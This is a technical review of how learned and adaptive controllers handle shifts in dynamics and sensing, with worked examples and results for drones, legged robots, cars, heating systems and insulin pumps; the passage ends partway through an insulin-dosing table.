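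A follow-up, *Flying a Quadrotor with Unknown Actuators and Sensor Configuration* (2024), also treated the positions of the motors and the inertial unit as unknown. The method needed two extra throws, each ending in a catch, to locate the inertial unit. Few operators would use this procedure on a delivery drone, but a drone in open air could use smaller pulses while keeping its feedback control on, as the quadrotor with the rotor test signal did.

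### Identification inside a policy's memory

A learned policy can also adapt without estimating any named parameter. RAPTOR, the network that Eschmann and colleagues trained to fly many different quadrotors, adapts through a memory of 16 values that it updates at every step. The network has only 2,084 adjustable numbers. Its inputs are the drone's position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate, and the network's previous command.

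The policy can learn about the drone's dynamics by comparing these inputs over time. If the drone accelerates more than expected after a command, it has more thrust for its weight. If every response comes late, its motors are slow.

The 1,000 simulated quadrotors used in training had masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms and maximum thrusts from 1.5 to 5 times their weight. Each had its own teacher, which took about half an hour to train on one processor core. The student network then flew all the simulated quadrotors, and the teachers supplied the right commands for the states it reached. This method resembles DAgger, except that the student trains only on its latest flights. The student never received a quadrotor's parameters, so it had to rely on clues like those above. The whole process took about a day and a half on a laptop.

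Eschmann and colleagues examined what the memory contained by fitting a linear formula that predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio from its 16 values. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation between quadrotors in new simulated flights, with a typical error of about 0.2. The estimate quickly reached the right range and improved as the flight went on. The quadrotors came from the training set, so the result does not show how accurate the formula would be for an unusual drone. It shows that the memory contains information about the ratio, but not how the policy uses it.

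On a real 35-gram Crazyflie, RAPTOR, which adapts to many drones, followed a figure of eight almost as accurately as a policy trained specifically for that drone. Its typical error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for the specialised policy.

### Outside RAPTOR's training range

Eschmann and colleagues tested the network under several conditions that training had not included. Every simulated quadrotor had a rigid frame and four identical propellers. When the researchers replaced up to three of one drone's two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones, it still flew stably and could follow a path. The network also controlled a drone with a flexible frame.

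Each simulated quadrotor kept the same parameters throughout a training episode, so changes during flight were also new to the policy. When the team rested a tool on top of a flying drone, the policy adjusted to the extra weight without a lasting loss of height. The random outside forces in its training may have helped. Training episodes lasted 5 seconds, but the policy flew real drones for several minutes, until their batteries ran out.

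Performance was worse on a simulated quadrotor with a maximum thrust of about 12 times its weight, more than twice the highest ratio in training. The drone remained stable and could follow fast paths, but its height error was large. Tracking was excellent with thrust limited to five times its weight, which suggests that the high thrust-to-weight ratio caused the error.

The clearest failure on real drones came from delayed sensor data. Some drones oscillated slowly up and down when an external camera system sent velocity readings directly to the policy. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think the policy relies heavily on changes in velocity to estimate the effects of its commands. If so, the delay was an observation shift that caused the policy to estimate the drone's dynamics incorrectly. Adding recent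 accelerometer readings to the velocity signal substantially reduced the oscillation.

The target's path can cause a similar mistake, because the policy receives the drone's position and velocity relative to the target. If the target suddenly speeds up, the readings look like those from a drone with impossibly strong motors, so half the training flights followed smoothly moving targets.

### Why extra inputs did not help the racing policy

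RAPTOR's success with memory seems to conflict with the results of Ferede and colleagues, whose general racing policy did not clearly improve when given recent actions, recent states or the true model constants. Since even the true constants did not clearly help, a lack of information is unlikely to be what limited the policy. It may instead have failed to learn how to use the information. Ferede and colleagues trained one policy with reinforcement learning on all the simulated drones at once, while RAPTOR's student copied teachers that had each learned to fly a single drone. Eschmann and colleagues had first tried to train one network with memory directly with reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it would succeed.

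The racing policy may also have had less to gain from adaptation. It already received the measured speed of each rotor, which RAPTOR does not. Its simulated drones were more alike too, and a single compromise works better across similar drones. The constants for roll and pitch varied by a factor of 4, whereas the comparable ratio of torque to rotational inertia varied by a factor of 30 in RAPTOR's training.

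The tasks also differed, since one policy raced through gates and the other held a position or followed a path. No experiment has varied these factors separately. Training a racing policy to imitate specialists, with and without memory, would show whether the training method explains the difference.

### A policy with an adjustable disturbance model

Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, combine an explicit estimate with a learned policy. Published in June 2026, their method represents the residual force h as an average of 25 wave-shaped functions:

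h(z) ≈ (1/25) Σ αᵢ cos(σ wᵢ·z + cᵢ)

Here z contains the drone's velocity, orientation and last command, and the wᵢ and cᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed. Each αᵢ has three components, one for each direction of the force. The bandwidth σ determines how sharply the force changes with the drone's state. During flight, the drone adjusts both the weights αᵢ and σ, which changes the shape of the basis functions, whereas Neural-Fly's basis functions stay the same.

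In training, the program draws random values of αᵢ and σ, generates the corresponding forces and gives the values to the policy. This takes 50 seconds on a graphics processor. In flight, the software measures the residual force at each step, adjusts αᵢ and σ slightly to reduce the squared prediction error, and passes the new values to the policy.

The team flew a Crazyflie under three changing conditions. The table gives the typical position error in centimetres, along with the error of the best of four other adaptive controllers.

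| Condition | Kernel-based policy | Same policy, estimates frozen | Best other controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing in and out of ground effect | 6.4 | 14.4 | 7.1 |
| Wind varying from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Hanging payload, 20% of the drone's mass | 6.7 | 15.2 | 7.2 |

On the real drone, the improvement over the best alternative was 6 to 10 per cent, against 8 to 33 per cent in the four simulated tests. The gain may have been lower partly because the team made the updates five times smaller on the real drone to avoid aggressive reactions to noisy data. The frozen version is also a weak baseline, because its policy had learned to rely on estimates that were now wrong.

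Zhou and colleagues note that the method has no proof of stability. They did not observe bursting, but warn that it could occur when conditions change quickly or the data contain too little variation. They suggest that the drone could choose movements that provide more informative data. They also note that the method does not handle values of αᵢ and σ outside the training range. The software restricts both to preset ranges, so a disturbance that requires larger values would leave the policy with a wrong estimate. They propose an OOD detector for these values, followed by quick retraining.

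### Estimates that a person can inspect

An explicit estimate is easier to check. If recursive least squares finds that one rotor's thrust gain has fallen by 15 per cent, a mechanic can examine that rotor. The software can also reject impossible values, such as a negative mass. RAPTOR's 16 memory values are not labelled as physical quantities. The kernel-based policy's coefficients have no individual physical meaning either, but an engineer can compare the force they predict with the measured force.

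However, an estimate of a named parameter can point to the wrong cause. If the model omits quadratic drag, the fit may attribute the missing force to a weak rotor, leading a mechanic to inspect a healthy part. A hidden estimate doesn't have to divide the effects among named causes. RAPTOR can fly a drone by estimating its thrust-to-weight ratio, even if its data cannot distinguish a weak motor from a heavy load. This may be enough for control, but a mechanic still needs to know which of the two has changed.

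Both kinds of estimate depend on the variation in the data. After a long hover, a policy's memory contains no more evidence about drag at high speed than a least-squares estimator does, so the policy falls back on what was typical in training. RAPTOR's weights stay fixed in flight, so it cannot have the windup that affects least squares. But its memory is still part of a feedback loop, and the vertical oscillations show that such a loop can go wrong. RAPTOR also has no P matrix whose growth would let an engineer detect the problem beforehand.

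A linear formula like the one for RAPTOR's thrust-to-weight ratio lets an operator partly read a controller's hidden estimate. Fitting the formula requires many flights with known parameters, usually simulated, and it may become unreliable on unfamiliar drones, the kind an operator wants to diagnose.

An operator can instead use the hidden estimate to control the drone and run recursive least squares alongside it for maintenance. The least-squares estimator can then pause during a hover and resume when the drone manoeuvres. Because its output doesn't reach the motors, an error in it could cause a needless inspection but not a burst.

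## Whether robustness to one kind of shift carries over to another

RAPTOR flew drones of very different weights, but some of them oscillated when its velocity readings arrived late. Its training had covered a wide range of dynamics but not this observation shift. Such a controller can fairly be called robust to payload changes, but not to sensor lag. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers usually design a robust policy for one type of disturbance and often test it in a single, purpose-built environment.

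### Training for the worst case

Domain randomization usually maximizes a policy's average return, its total reward per flight, over many simulated machines. Stricter forms of robust learning maximize the return on the worst machine:

max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P)

Here π is the policy, P is one possible version of the dynamics, U is the set of versions that the engineer wants to prepare for, and J is the expected return. Suppose an engineer has three racing policies and measures the return in gates passed per flight:

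| Policy | Healthy motors | Weak motors | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Moderate | 30 | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| Slow | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The fast policy has the best average if both conditions are equally common, and it keeps a better average than the moderate policy unless the motors are weak in more than 59 per cent of flights. The moderate policy has the best worst case, so a designer choosing on that basis would pick it even if the motors were weak in only one flight in a thousand.

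Suppose the engineer adds to U a drone whose motors can barely lift it. On this drone, the fast policy passes no gates, the moderate one passes 3 and the slow one passes 8. The worst-case rule now selects the slow policy, so a healthy drone that could pass 50 gates passes only 8. Too large a set makes a controller conservative in every condition, although a policy with memory can avoid some of this loss of performance by slowing down only when it detects weak motors.

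### Training against an adversary

Nobody can calculate the minimum over U exactly in a realistic simulator, so adversarial training approximates it with a second learned network, the adversary. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the best-known version, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, from 2017. The adversary receives the same observation as the policy and chooses a disturbance, such as a push. Its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, so it learns to push where the policy is weakest while the policy learns to withstand the pushes. The engineer has to limit the strength of the pushes, or the adversary will crash every flight and the policy will learn nothing.

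In adversarial training, a policy learns to withstand only the disturbances that the adversary finds. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, warn that such approximations of the worst case leave blind spots, which can make a policy unstable or overcautious. As part of their remedy, they use Boltzmann weights to train more often on the simulated machines that the current policy handles badly. In the usual form, each machine's weight is proportional to exp(−return/τ). If two machines have returns of 10 and 8 and τ = 2, the harder one gets 73 per cent of the training. A very large τ gives equal weights, as in domain randomization, while a very small one puts almost all the weight on the worst machine. Kim and Sreenath report better results than earlier robust methods on unfamiliar dynamics, but these results don't show how the policies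 would cope with a faulty sensor.

### Robustness to a ball of distributions

In distributionally robust control, the engineer prepares for a set of probability distributions, usually all those within some distance of a best guess. This is commonly the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In its second-order form, a ball of radius 10 centimetres around a drone's predicted position includes both the case where every flight is off by 10 centimetres and the case where 1 per cent of flights are off by 1 metre, since √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1.

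Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, use such a ball to plan routes past obstacles. The probability of a collision must stay below a limit β for every distribution in the ball. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on the predicted distribution alone. For a second-order ball of radius ρ, it reads:

average squared clearance in the worst fraction β of cases ≥ ρ²/β

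With β = 5 per cent and ρ = 4 centimetres, the right-hand side is 0.032 m², which corresponds to a clearance of about 18 centimetres. Doubling ρ doubles the clearance to about 36 centimetres, which may rule out a narrow gap that the drone could have flown through safely.

The planner is safe only if the true distribution lies inside the ball, and a drone in flight can't check this because it experiences only one state at a time. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, published a controller in September 2025 that keeps the true distribution inside by design. It builds on L1 adaptive control, one of the methods in the Neural-Fly wind tests, and adds a correction to the machine's normal commands:

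1. A predictor calculates the next state from the known model and the current estimate of the unknown forces.
2. At fixed intervals, the controller converts the prediction error into a new estimate of those forces.
3. A low-pass filter removes rapid changes from the estimate, and the controller subtracts the result from its command.

The guarantee is that the distribution of the machine's true state always stays within a distance ρ of the distribution the model predicts. An engineer can calculate ρ before the first flight. The guarantee covers wrong or missing forces, random disturbances and a different distribution of starting states. But it only keeps the real machine close to the modelled one, so if the modelled drone flies into a wall, the real one probably will too.

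The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The modelled machine, with its normal controller, must be strongly stable, so that any two noise-free flights converge at some rate λ. At λ = 2 per second, a gap of 1 metre shrinks to 14 centimetres in one second. This is hard to verify if the normal controller is a neural network.
- The engineer must know limits on how large the unknown terms are and how quickly they change with the state.
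- Unknown forces that the actuators can't directly oppose must be weak compared with λ.
- The effect of a command may vary with time but not with the state. This excludes the full motion of a quadrotor, whose thrust direction depends on its tilt.
- The controller must receive the true state.

The last assumption rules out sensor faults. If a position reading drifts, the controller treats the drift as the effect of an unknown force and pushes against a force that doesn't exist. The certificate for dynamics shifts therefore doesn't cover observation shifts.

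Gahlawat and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and Hakobyan and colleagues tested the controller in simulation. A robot moved in two dimensions among moving obstacles, and its true dynamics contained forces and noise that the planner's model omitted. The robot followed each of four paths 100 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, numerical instability or the planner failing to find a route.

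| Path | Accurate model, no correction | Wrong model, no correction | Wrong model, L1 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| Lissajous curve | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Spiral | 2 | 44 | 1 |

The correction works in these conditions. However, Hakobyan and colleagues used the certified radius only as a starting point and then tuned it to balance caution against performance, so the results don't test the certified guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each planning step separately, so a collision probability of up to 5 per cent per step could add up to a large risk over a whole flight. It no longer holds whenever the planner finds no route.

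### Disturbing one part of the loop at a time

Robust Gymnasium is a set of more than 60 simulated tasks that lets researchers disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment separately or together. The disturbances can be random or adversarial and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* reports the returns of a two-legged runner that Gu and colleagues trained without noise and then tested with noise. The runner scored 5,751 without noise, 3,790 (34 per cent less) when noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 was added to its actions, and 901 (84 per cent less) when the same amount was added to its observations. An engineer who had tested only action noise would have badly underestimated the effect of a noisy sensor. The comparison doesn't show that observation noise is worse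 in general, because 0.10 may be a small change to an action and a large one to a joint reading.

Testing with random noise can also make a policy look more robust than it is. Gu and colleagues asked a large language model to choose false readings for a four-legged robot, with noise levels between 0.2 and 0.8. These readings lowered the robot's reward more than random noise from the same range did.

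This policy had no robust training, so the experiment shows that sensitivity differs between components but not whether robustness carries over. In an experiment that comes closer to testing this, ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that alters its observations, was tested on changes in the workspace, such as a door whose distance and handle height varied together. It was less robust than RSC, a method developed for such misleading correlations. But the comparison did not include an ordinary policy, so ATLA's training may still have helped somewhat. The changes were also present during training, so the experiment is a poor test of unfamiliar conditions.

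Wibowo and colleagues found clearer reversals in published results for a simulated robot hand controlled from camera images. They calculated how much of its training performance each learning method lost when the scene changed. With strongly changed colours, a method called PIE-G lost 30 per cent and one called SGQN lost 64 per cent. With a strongly changed camera position, PIE-G lost 81 per cent and SGQN lost 43 per cent. The percentages are approximate because they read the training performance off published graphs.

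Only the camera change is an observation shift under their broad definition of the state. The narrower definition leaves out the scene's appearance, so both changes count as observation shifts, and by that definition robustness failed to carry over even within one category. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports a similar failure among dynamics shifts. Its policy adapted less well to changes in a robot's body shape, which the paper attributes to the absence of such changes from the training data.

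### Five changes in a Gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed each of the five factors of the control loop separately. A program learned to reach a goal on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles, seeing only the cells around it. After 250 attempts, one factor changed, and the program continued learning for another 150:

- **Starting state:** the program started on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom.
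- **Observation:** its view shifted by one cell in both directions.
- **Policy implementation:** the software rounded the numbers from which it chose an action.
- **Dynamics:** the obstacles began to move.
- **Reward:** each step cost more, while hitting an obstacle and reaching the goal counted for less.

They measured the response with an adaptation score between 0 and 1:

score = √(F × E) / (1 + t (1 − R)(1 − E))

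E is the final success rate, and F is the average success rate after the change, adjusted part of the way towards the average before the change. The recovery time t is measured as a fraction of the period after the change, and R is the rise from the lowest success rate to the final one. For the learning method DQN after the observation change, F was 0.644, E 0.612, t 0.85 and R 0.444, which gives a score of 0.628/1.18, or 0.53. The table shows the average scores of three standard learning methods over five runs.

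| Factor changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN performed best of the three methods after the dynamics change and worst after the observation change, while PPO's ranking was the reverse. A test of only one change would have put either DQN or PPO first, depending on which change was tested.

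The score F is flawed because it rises with performance before the change. A method that fell from an average of 95 per cent success to 50 would get an F of 0.65, while one that stayed at 50 per cent would get 0.50. The reversal doesn't depend on this flaw, since it also appears in the plain success rates. DQN averaged 80 per cent and PPO 46 after the dynamics change, but DQN averaged 44 per cent and PPO 76 after the observation change.

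Scores varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues caution that several differences between methods are small compared with that variation. PPO was also still improving when the change came, with a success rate of 73 per cent against DQN's 96, so some of its apparent recovery may have been improvement that would have happened without the change.

### How far this applies to aircraft

The Gridworld results show that the ranking of learning methods can change depending on which factor shifts, but they can't be used to predict which method will suit a drone. A program that bumps into an obstacle on the grid stays in its cell and tries again. It has no momentum, motor lag or tilt to control, and it can fail dozens of times while it learns. The sizes of the shifts are also arbitrary, since nobody can say how strong a gust would be equivalent to moving an obstacle one cell.

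The racing drone of Bahnam and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Its time-trial policy, trained with wide variations in the dynamics, succeeded in about 90 per cent of simulated runs but in only five of seven real flights. Seven flights is a small sample, but the failures are known to have come from accelerometer saturation, which was not part of the dynamics varied in training.

Wibowo and colleagues also classified the experiments in 11 earlier studies of robustness and adaptation, and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism or in how the hardware implements the policy. One of the studies also changed the background colours of a driving game, which is an observation shift under the narrower definition of the state. Wibowo and colleagues chose the 11 studies as illustrations, not as a survey of the field, and researchers do study disturbed observations, as in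 ATLA.

### The case for broad training

One possible explanation for these failures is narrow training. Many causes have the same effect on a drone. Thin air, a chipped propeller and a low battery all reduce thrust, so a policy trained with varied thrust has in effect been trained for all three. RAPTOR flew with a flexible frame and mismatched propellers, although its training included neither. If training also varies delays, sensor noise and lighting, most real conditions may resemble something in the training.

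Some results support the view that robustness to one kind of shift can carry over to another. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) tested one training method on six simulated walking and running tasks. Overall, policies trained with it did better than those trained with other methods under changes in mass, action noise and small amounts of observation noise. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) found that policies trained on recordings withstood disturbed actions better when the recordings covered more states and actions. Adding recordings with disturbed actions did not by itself improve robustness significantly, so broad coverage seems to have mattered more than training on the particular disturbance.

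But training across a wide range of conditions helps only with the factors that the engineer thought to vary. Adding delays to RAPTOR's training would probably stop the oscillation, but it would not show how the policy would handle some other effect that the training left out.

A better test would leave one kind of shift out of training. Researchers could train one group of policies on every kind of shift except sensor faults, a second on every kind including sensor faults, and a third without any variation, then test all three with sensor faults. Suppose the third group succeeds in 50 per cent of flights and the second in 90 per cent. If the first group succeeds in 80 per cent, three quarters of the benefit has carried over; if it succeeds in 52 per cent, almost none has. Repeating this for each kind of shift, with several training runs per group and some flights on real drones, would show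 which kinds broad training can handle without including them. None of the experiments above has this design. Accident records from large fleets would also help, because if robustness carries over from broad training, few crashes should have causes outside the training range.

### What a claim of robustness should state

Wibowo and colleagues recommend that researchers state which factor changed, how and by how much they changed it, and whether the change came before or during operation. Researchers should also say whether the policy kept learning, include a comparison without the change, and report the variation between independent runs. For a drone, they should also report what the state included and where the controller got its state estimate, because an external camera system removes many of the observation shifts that occur outdoors. For a worst-case claim, they should also give the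 limits of the set U.

By this standard, the claim "MAVEN is robust to rotor damage" is too broad. A sound claim would cover only a partial loss of thrust from one rotor, present before take-off, on a drone that gets its position from external cameras.

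## The same shifts in walking robots, cars, buildings and insulin pumps

Any machine with a control loop can undergo the same kinds of shift as a drone. A heavy load changes a walking robot's dynamics, and a drifting glucose sensor gives an insulin pump inaccurate observations. But the machines differ in how soon an error causes harm and how they can safely respond.

### Walking robots and Rapid Motor Adaptation

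The ground under a walking robot can change from one step to the next, a load usually stays the same for a whole trip, and motors wear over months. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, treats all of these as hidden conditions that the robot can infer from its own motion:

1. In simulation, a program chooses 17 numbers that describe the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the terrain. A network compresses them into eight numbers.
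2. A policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning, with these eight numbers among its inputs.
3. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of motion and commands. It trains on walks that its own estimates produced, including the bad early ones, for the same reason that DAgger trains on the learner's own flights.
4. On the real robot, the module updates the eight numbers 10 times a second, while the policy commands the joints 100 times a second.

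In simulation, RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of attempts, close to the 76.2 per cent of a policy that received the true conditions. Domain randomization alone succeeded in 62.4 per cent, and a version that estimated the physical quantities themselves succeeded in 56.5 per cent. As with RAPTOR, RMA's policy doesn't have to distinguish quantities that affect the motion in the same way.

The real robot carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, equal to its own weight, although the training loads only went up to 6 kilograms. With its feet wrapped in plastic, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of attempts, and it walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent. The paper lists wear as one reason for adapting, but its experiments varied motor strength only in simulation, and by at most slightly more than 20 per cent.

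A successor, *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026), went back to physical estimates, training a module to estimate the robot's load and the range of each joint from 0.4 seconds of motion. The team tested it on a real 15.7-kilogram Go2, with ten trials per condition. The comparison policy assumed an unmodified robot.

| Change | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
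|---|---|---|
| One front leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| One front leg limited to 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

The improvement is large, but a robot that fails half the time with a 5-kilogram load is not yet reliable. The comparison policy was also a weak baseline because it was given a wrong description of the robot's body. Physical estimates may have worked better here than in RMA because a stiff leg and a heavy trunk affect the motion in clearly different ways.

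Evidence on motor wear still comes mainly from simulation. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* multiplies each joint's command by a health value between 0 and 1, much like a rotor's effectiveness factor, and estimates these values from the last ten steps. With up to eight of a simulated Go2's twelve joints weakened, the policy averaged a score of 36.1 on flat ground, compared with 18.2 for a policy trained with the same damage but without health values.

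A robot with twelve motors can shift work from a weak joint to healthy ones, whereas a quadrotor needs all four rotors for normal flight. In Li and colleagues' tests, the robot used its stiff front leg as a crutch. Heavy robots are less able to compensate because their motors have less strength to spare for rapid corrective steps. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues therefore let the policy choose its stepping frequency after a motor loses power (*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, 2026). They tested this on a real 68-kilogram robot, but only on flat ground.

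A walking robot's natural fallback is to stop and lower its body to the ground. This works on a level floor if the robot is still upright, but it is less useful on stairs, where sudden drops caused some of RMA's failures.

### Cars and the friction that gentle driving doesn't reveal

The friction coefficient μ limits how hard a car can brake or turn. On a level road, the shortest stopping distance from a speed v is:

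distance = v² / (2μg)

A car braking from 20 m/s stops in 20 metres on a dry road with a friction coefficient of μ = 1.0, and in 68 metres on ice with μ = 0.3. The coefficient can change within a few metres of road, while tyre wear changes it over months.

Friction is hard to estimate because a car that stays well within its grip limit behaves much the same on any surface. Braking at 2 m/s² shows only that the friction coefficient μ is at least about 0.2. A hovering drone has the same problem, a lack of persistent excitation. The stiffness of a tyre's response to small forces gives some indication of friction, but Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that this signal is noisy and can mislead on some surfaces.

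*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates friction while a one-tenth-scale racing car is driving. The software compares the commanded speed and turning with the measured motion. When they differ, the tyres have begun to slip, and the acceleration at that moment divided by g gives the friction coefficient, μ. If the car starts to slip at 4.9 m/s², for example, μ is 0.5. The method needs no tyre model or training data, and it distinguished two surfaces correctly. But the tyres have to slip before it can estimate μ, which is acceptable on a racetrack and much less so in traffic.

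Ojala's alternative is to use one car's slip data to warn other cars. The method takes the moments of high slip from a recorded drive and fits a continuous friction estimate along the route, which cars could share. In simulation, it was more accurate than common methods that estimate friction during the drive. The shared estimate may still be wrong if it rains after the recording.

Early warning matters more for a car on ice than for a drone in wind. A drone can lean further to cancel an unexpected push, but steering cannot create grip, so the car has to slow down before the bend. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (Ward, Etter and colleagues, 2025) tests a small wheeled robot on an ice rink, among other places. Like Neural-Fly, its model keeps the learned basis functions fixed and updates their coefficients, here by recursive least squares. Neural-Fly uses its model to subtract a force, while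 the robot uses the updated model to choose a better path, and it had fewer collisions than with a fixed model.

### A racing controller that reuses its recordings

A controller can also adapt without estimating friction. Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee (2026), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction*, predict a car's motion by blending recorded drives. The software weights the recordings so that the blend matches the last moments of the current drive, then uses the rest of the blend as its prediction. Suppose two recordings with the same steering show sideways accelerations of 4 m/s² on a slippery road and 8 m/s² on a dry one. If the car has just measured 5 m/s², weights of 0.75 for the slippery recording and 0.25 for the dry one reproduce that value, so the prediction is based mostly on the slippery recording.

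The prediction error was 2.2 to 3.4 times as large with recordings from only the wrong surface as with recordings from the right one. With both sets pooled, it was at most 1.5 times as large. On small laboratory cars with low-grip tyres, the controller given the pooled data strayed 1.6 centimetres from the racing line, compared with 1.5 centimetres for a controller given only the matching data.

Beerwerth and colleagues also explain that pooling should fail at the entry to a bend or just after the surface changes, when the recent motion still fits the recordings from both surfaces but the motion that follows does not. In gentle driving, the recent motion doesn't reveal the friction either, but this does little harm because both surfaces give the same result. The method also needs recordings from a surface like the present one, so pooling dry and wet drives wouldn't be enough for ice.

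Tyres change more slowly, and a car can learn a new tyre model from little data. In *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (2023), engineers fitted a full-size Toyota Supra with different tyres, recorded three minutes of manual driving and trained a new tyre model in a few seconds. The car then drifted through figures of eight about as well as before, while a controller with a conventional tyre model got worse. *SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) continuously updates a correction to the tyre model. It treats the car's mass and shape as known and learns only the errors in the tyre forces, which vary with temperature, road surface and wear. In simulation, this cut the lap time from 109.4 to 98.6 seconds over ten laps. The correction doesn't identify the cause of the errors, so a worn tyre could go unnoticed, as a worn propeller can on a drone that keeps adapting.

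### Success rates and fallbacks on the road

A policy's success rate may not show how much it depends on friction. *SceneFactory* (2026) compared two driving policies in simulation. The first was trained partly on wet roads and given information about the weather, while the second was trained only on dry roads. On a moderately wet road, both reached their goals in 78 per cent of cases, but at the worst moment of a drive, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash averaged 28 m/s² for the first policy and 59 m/s² for the second. Tyres on that road could deliver only about 8 m/s², so both policies got into situations where braking alone could not prevent a crash.

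Changes in friction and visibility also need separate remedies, consistent with the evidence that robustness to one shift need not carry over to another. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), a controller that adapted only to friction succeeded in all tests on snow and 94 per cent of tests on a wet, dark road. One that adapted only to visibility succeeded in 50 per cent of tests on snow, no better than a controller that didn't adapt. A controller that adapted to both succeeded in every test in both conditions. The result on snow is clear, but the gap on the wet road is only one failure in every 18 runs.

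A car's usual fallback is to slow down and stop, which a quadrotor in the air cannot do. The car still needs room to stop, and on ice it needs over three times as much. A controller that overestimates friction can leave too little room. In simulations in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026), a controller that assumed a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.6 throughout crashed after 262 metres. The track began with a short dry section, followed by patches where μ ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Assuming 0.3 everywhere would keep the car within the friction limit on every patch, but would restrict it to 61 per cent of the possible cornering speed where μ is 0.8.

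Another fallback is a human driver. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes a system that records how well a vehicle detects pedestrians at each place and gives control to a person where detection has been poor before. Paudel notes that a person may not always be available.

### Buildings allow days for diagnosis

A building changes temperature slowly because its walls and contents store heat. A simple model is:

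C × (change in indoor temperature per hour) = heating + other gains − H × (indoor − outdoor temperature)

Here C is the heat needed to warm the building by 1°C, and H is the heat it loses per hour for each degree it is warmer than outdoors. Suppose C is 10 kWh per degree and H is 0.2 kW per degree, as in a well-built house. The time constant, C/H, is then 50 hours. If the heating fails at 20°C when it is 0°C outside, the house cools by 0.4°C in the first hour and 3.6°C in ten hours. By contrast, a quadrotor that loses a rotor can tip over in a fraction of a second.

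A learned heating controller can face several shifts at once. A new season brings outdoor temperatures that are missing from its training data. A change in occupancy alters how much heat people add to the building. Thirty people at a meeting, for example, give off roughly 3 kW. An ageing heat pump delivers less heat for the same command, a dynamics shift that develops over years.

Feedback hides this ageing, much as it hides propeller wear. The house needs 4 kW of heat to stay at 20°C in freezing weather. A new 10 kW heater runs 40 per cent of the time, and one that has lost a tenth of its output runs 44 per cent. The rooms are equally warm, so the fault first shows in the running time, or on the coldest day of the year, when the house may need more heat than the heater can supply.

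An empty house, unlike a flying drone, can be tested by turning its heating off and on. An engineer can switch off the heating for part of a night, record how fast the house cools, then turn the heating fully on. At 20°C indoors and 0°C outdoors, the house cools by 0.4°C an hour whatever the heater's condition. It then warms by 0.6°C an hour with a healthy heater and by 0.5°C with the weak one. Normal cooling followed by slow warming points to the heater, while faster cooling points to an open window or damaged insulation.

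Data from a slow system also arrive slowly, however. A 120-day winter spans only 58 of the house's time constants, while a drone motor with a time constant of 0.04 seconds goes through 58 of its own in 2.3 seconds. A learned heating controller may get no data from another cold spell for a year, so it depends heavily on a simulator or on data from other buildings. The natural fallback is an ordinary thermostat with fixed limits, which can run for weeks but leads to a higher energy bill.

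### Insulin pumps leave little room for experiments

An automated insulin system measures glucose under the skin every few minutes, and a controller sets the pump's dose. The patient's body is part of the dynamics. Exercise can make it more sensitive to insulin within hours, and illness can make it less sensitive. A drifting sensor adds an observation shift to this dynamics shift, and the resulting errors can compound.

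Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 mmol/L, the target is 6 mmol/L, and one unit of insulin normally lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, so the right correction is half a unit. The table shows the final glucose level if the controller doses for the reading it receives, assuming the patient has no meals or other insulin.

| Condition | Sensor reading | Dose | Final glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7 | 0.5 units | 6.0 |
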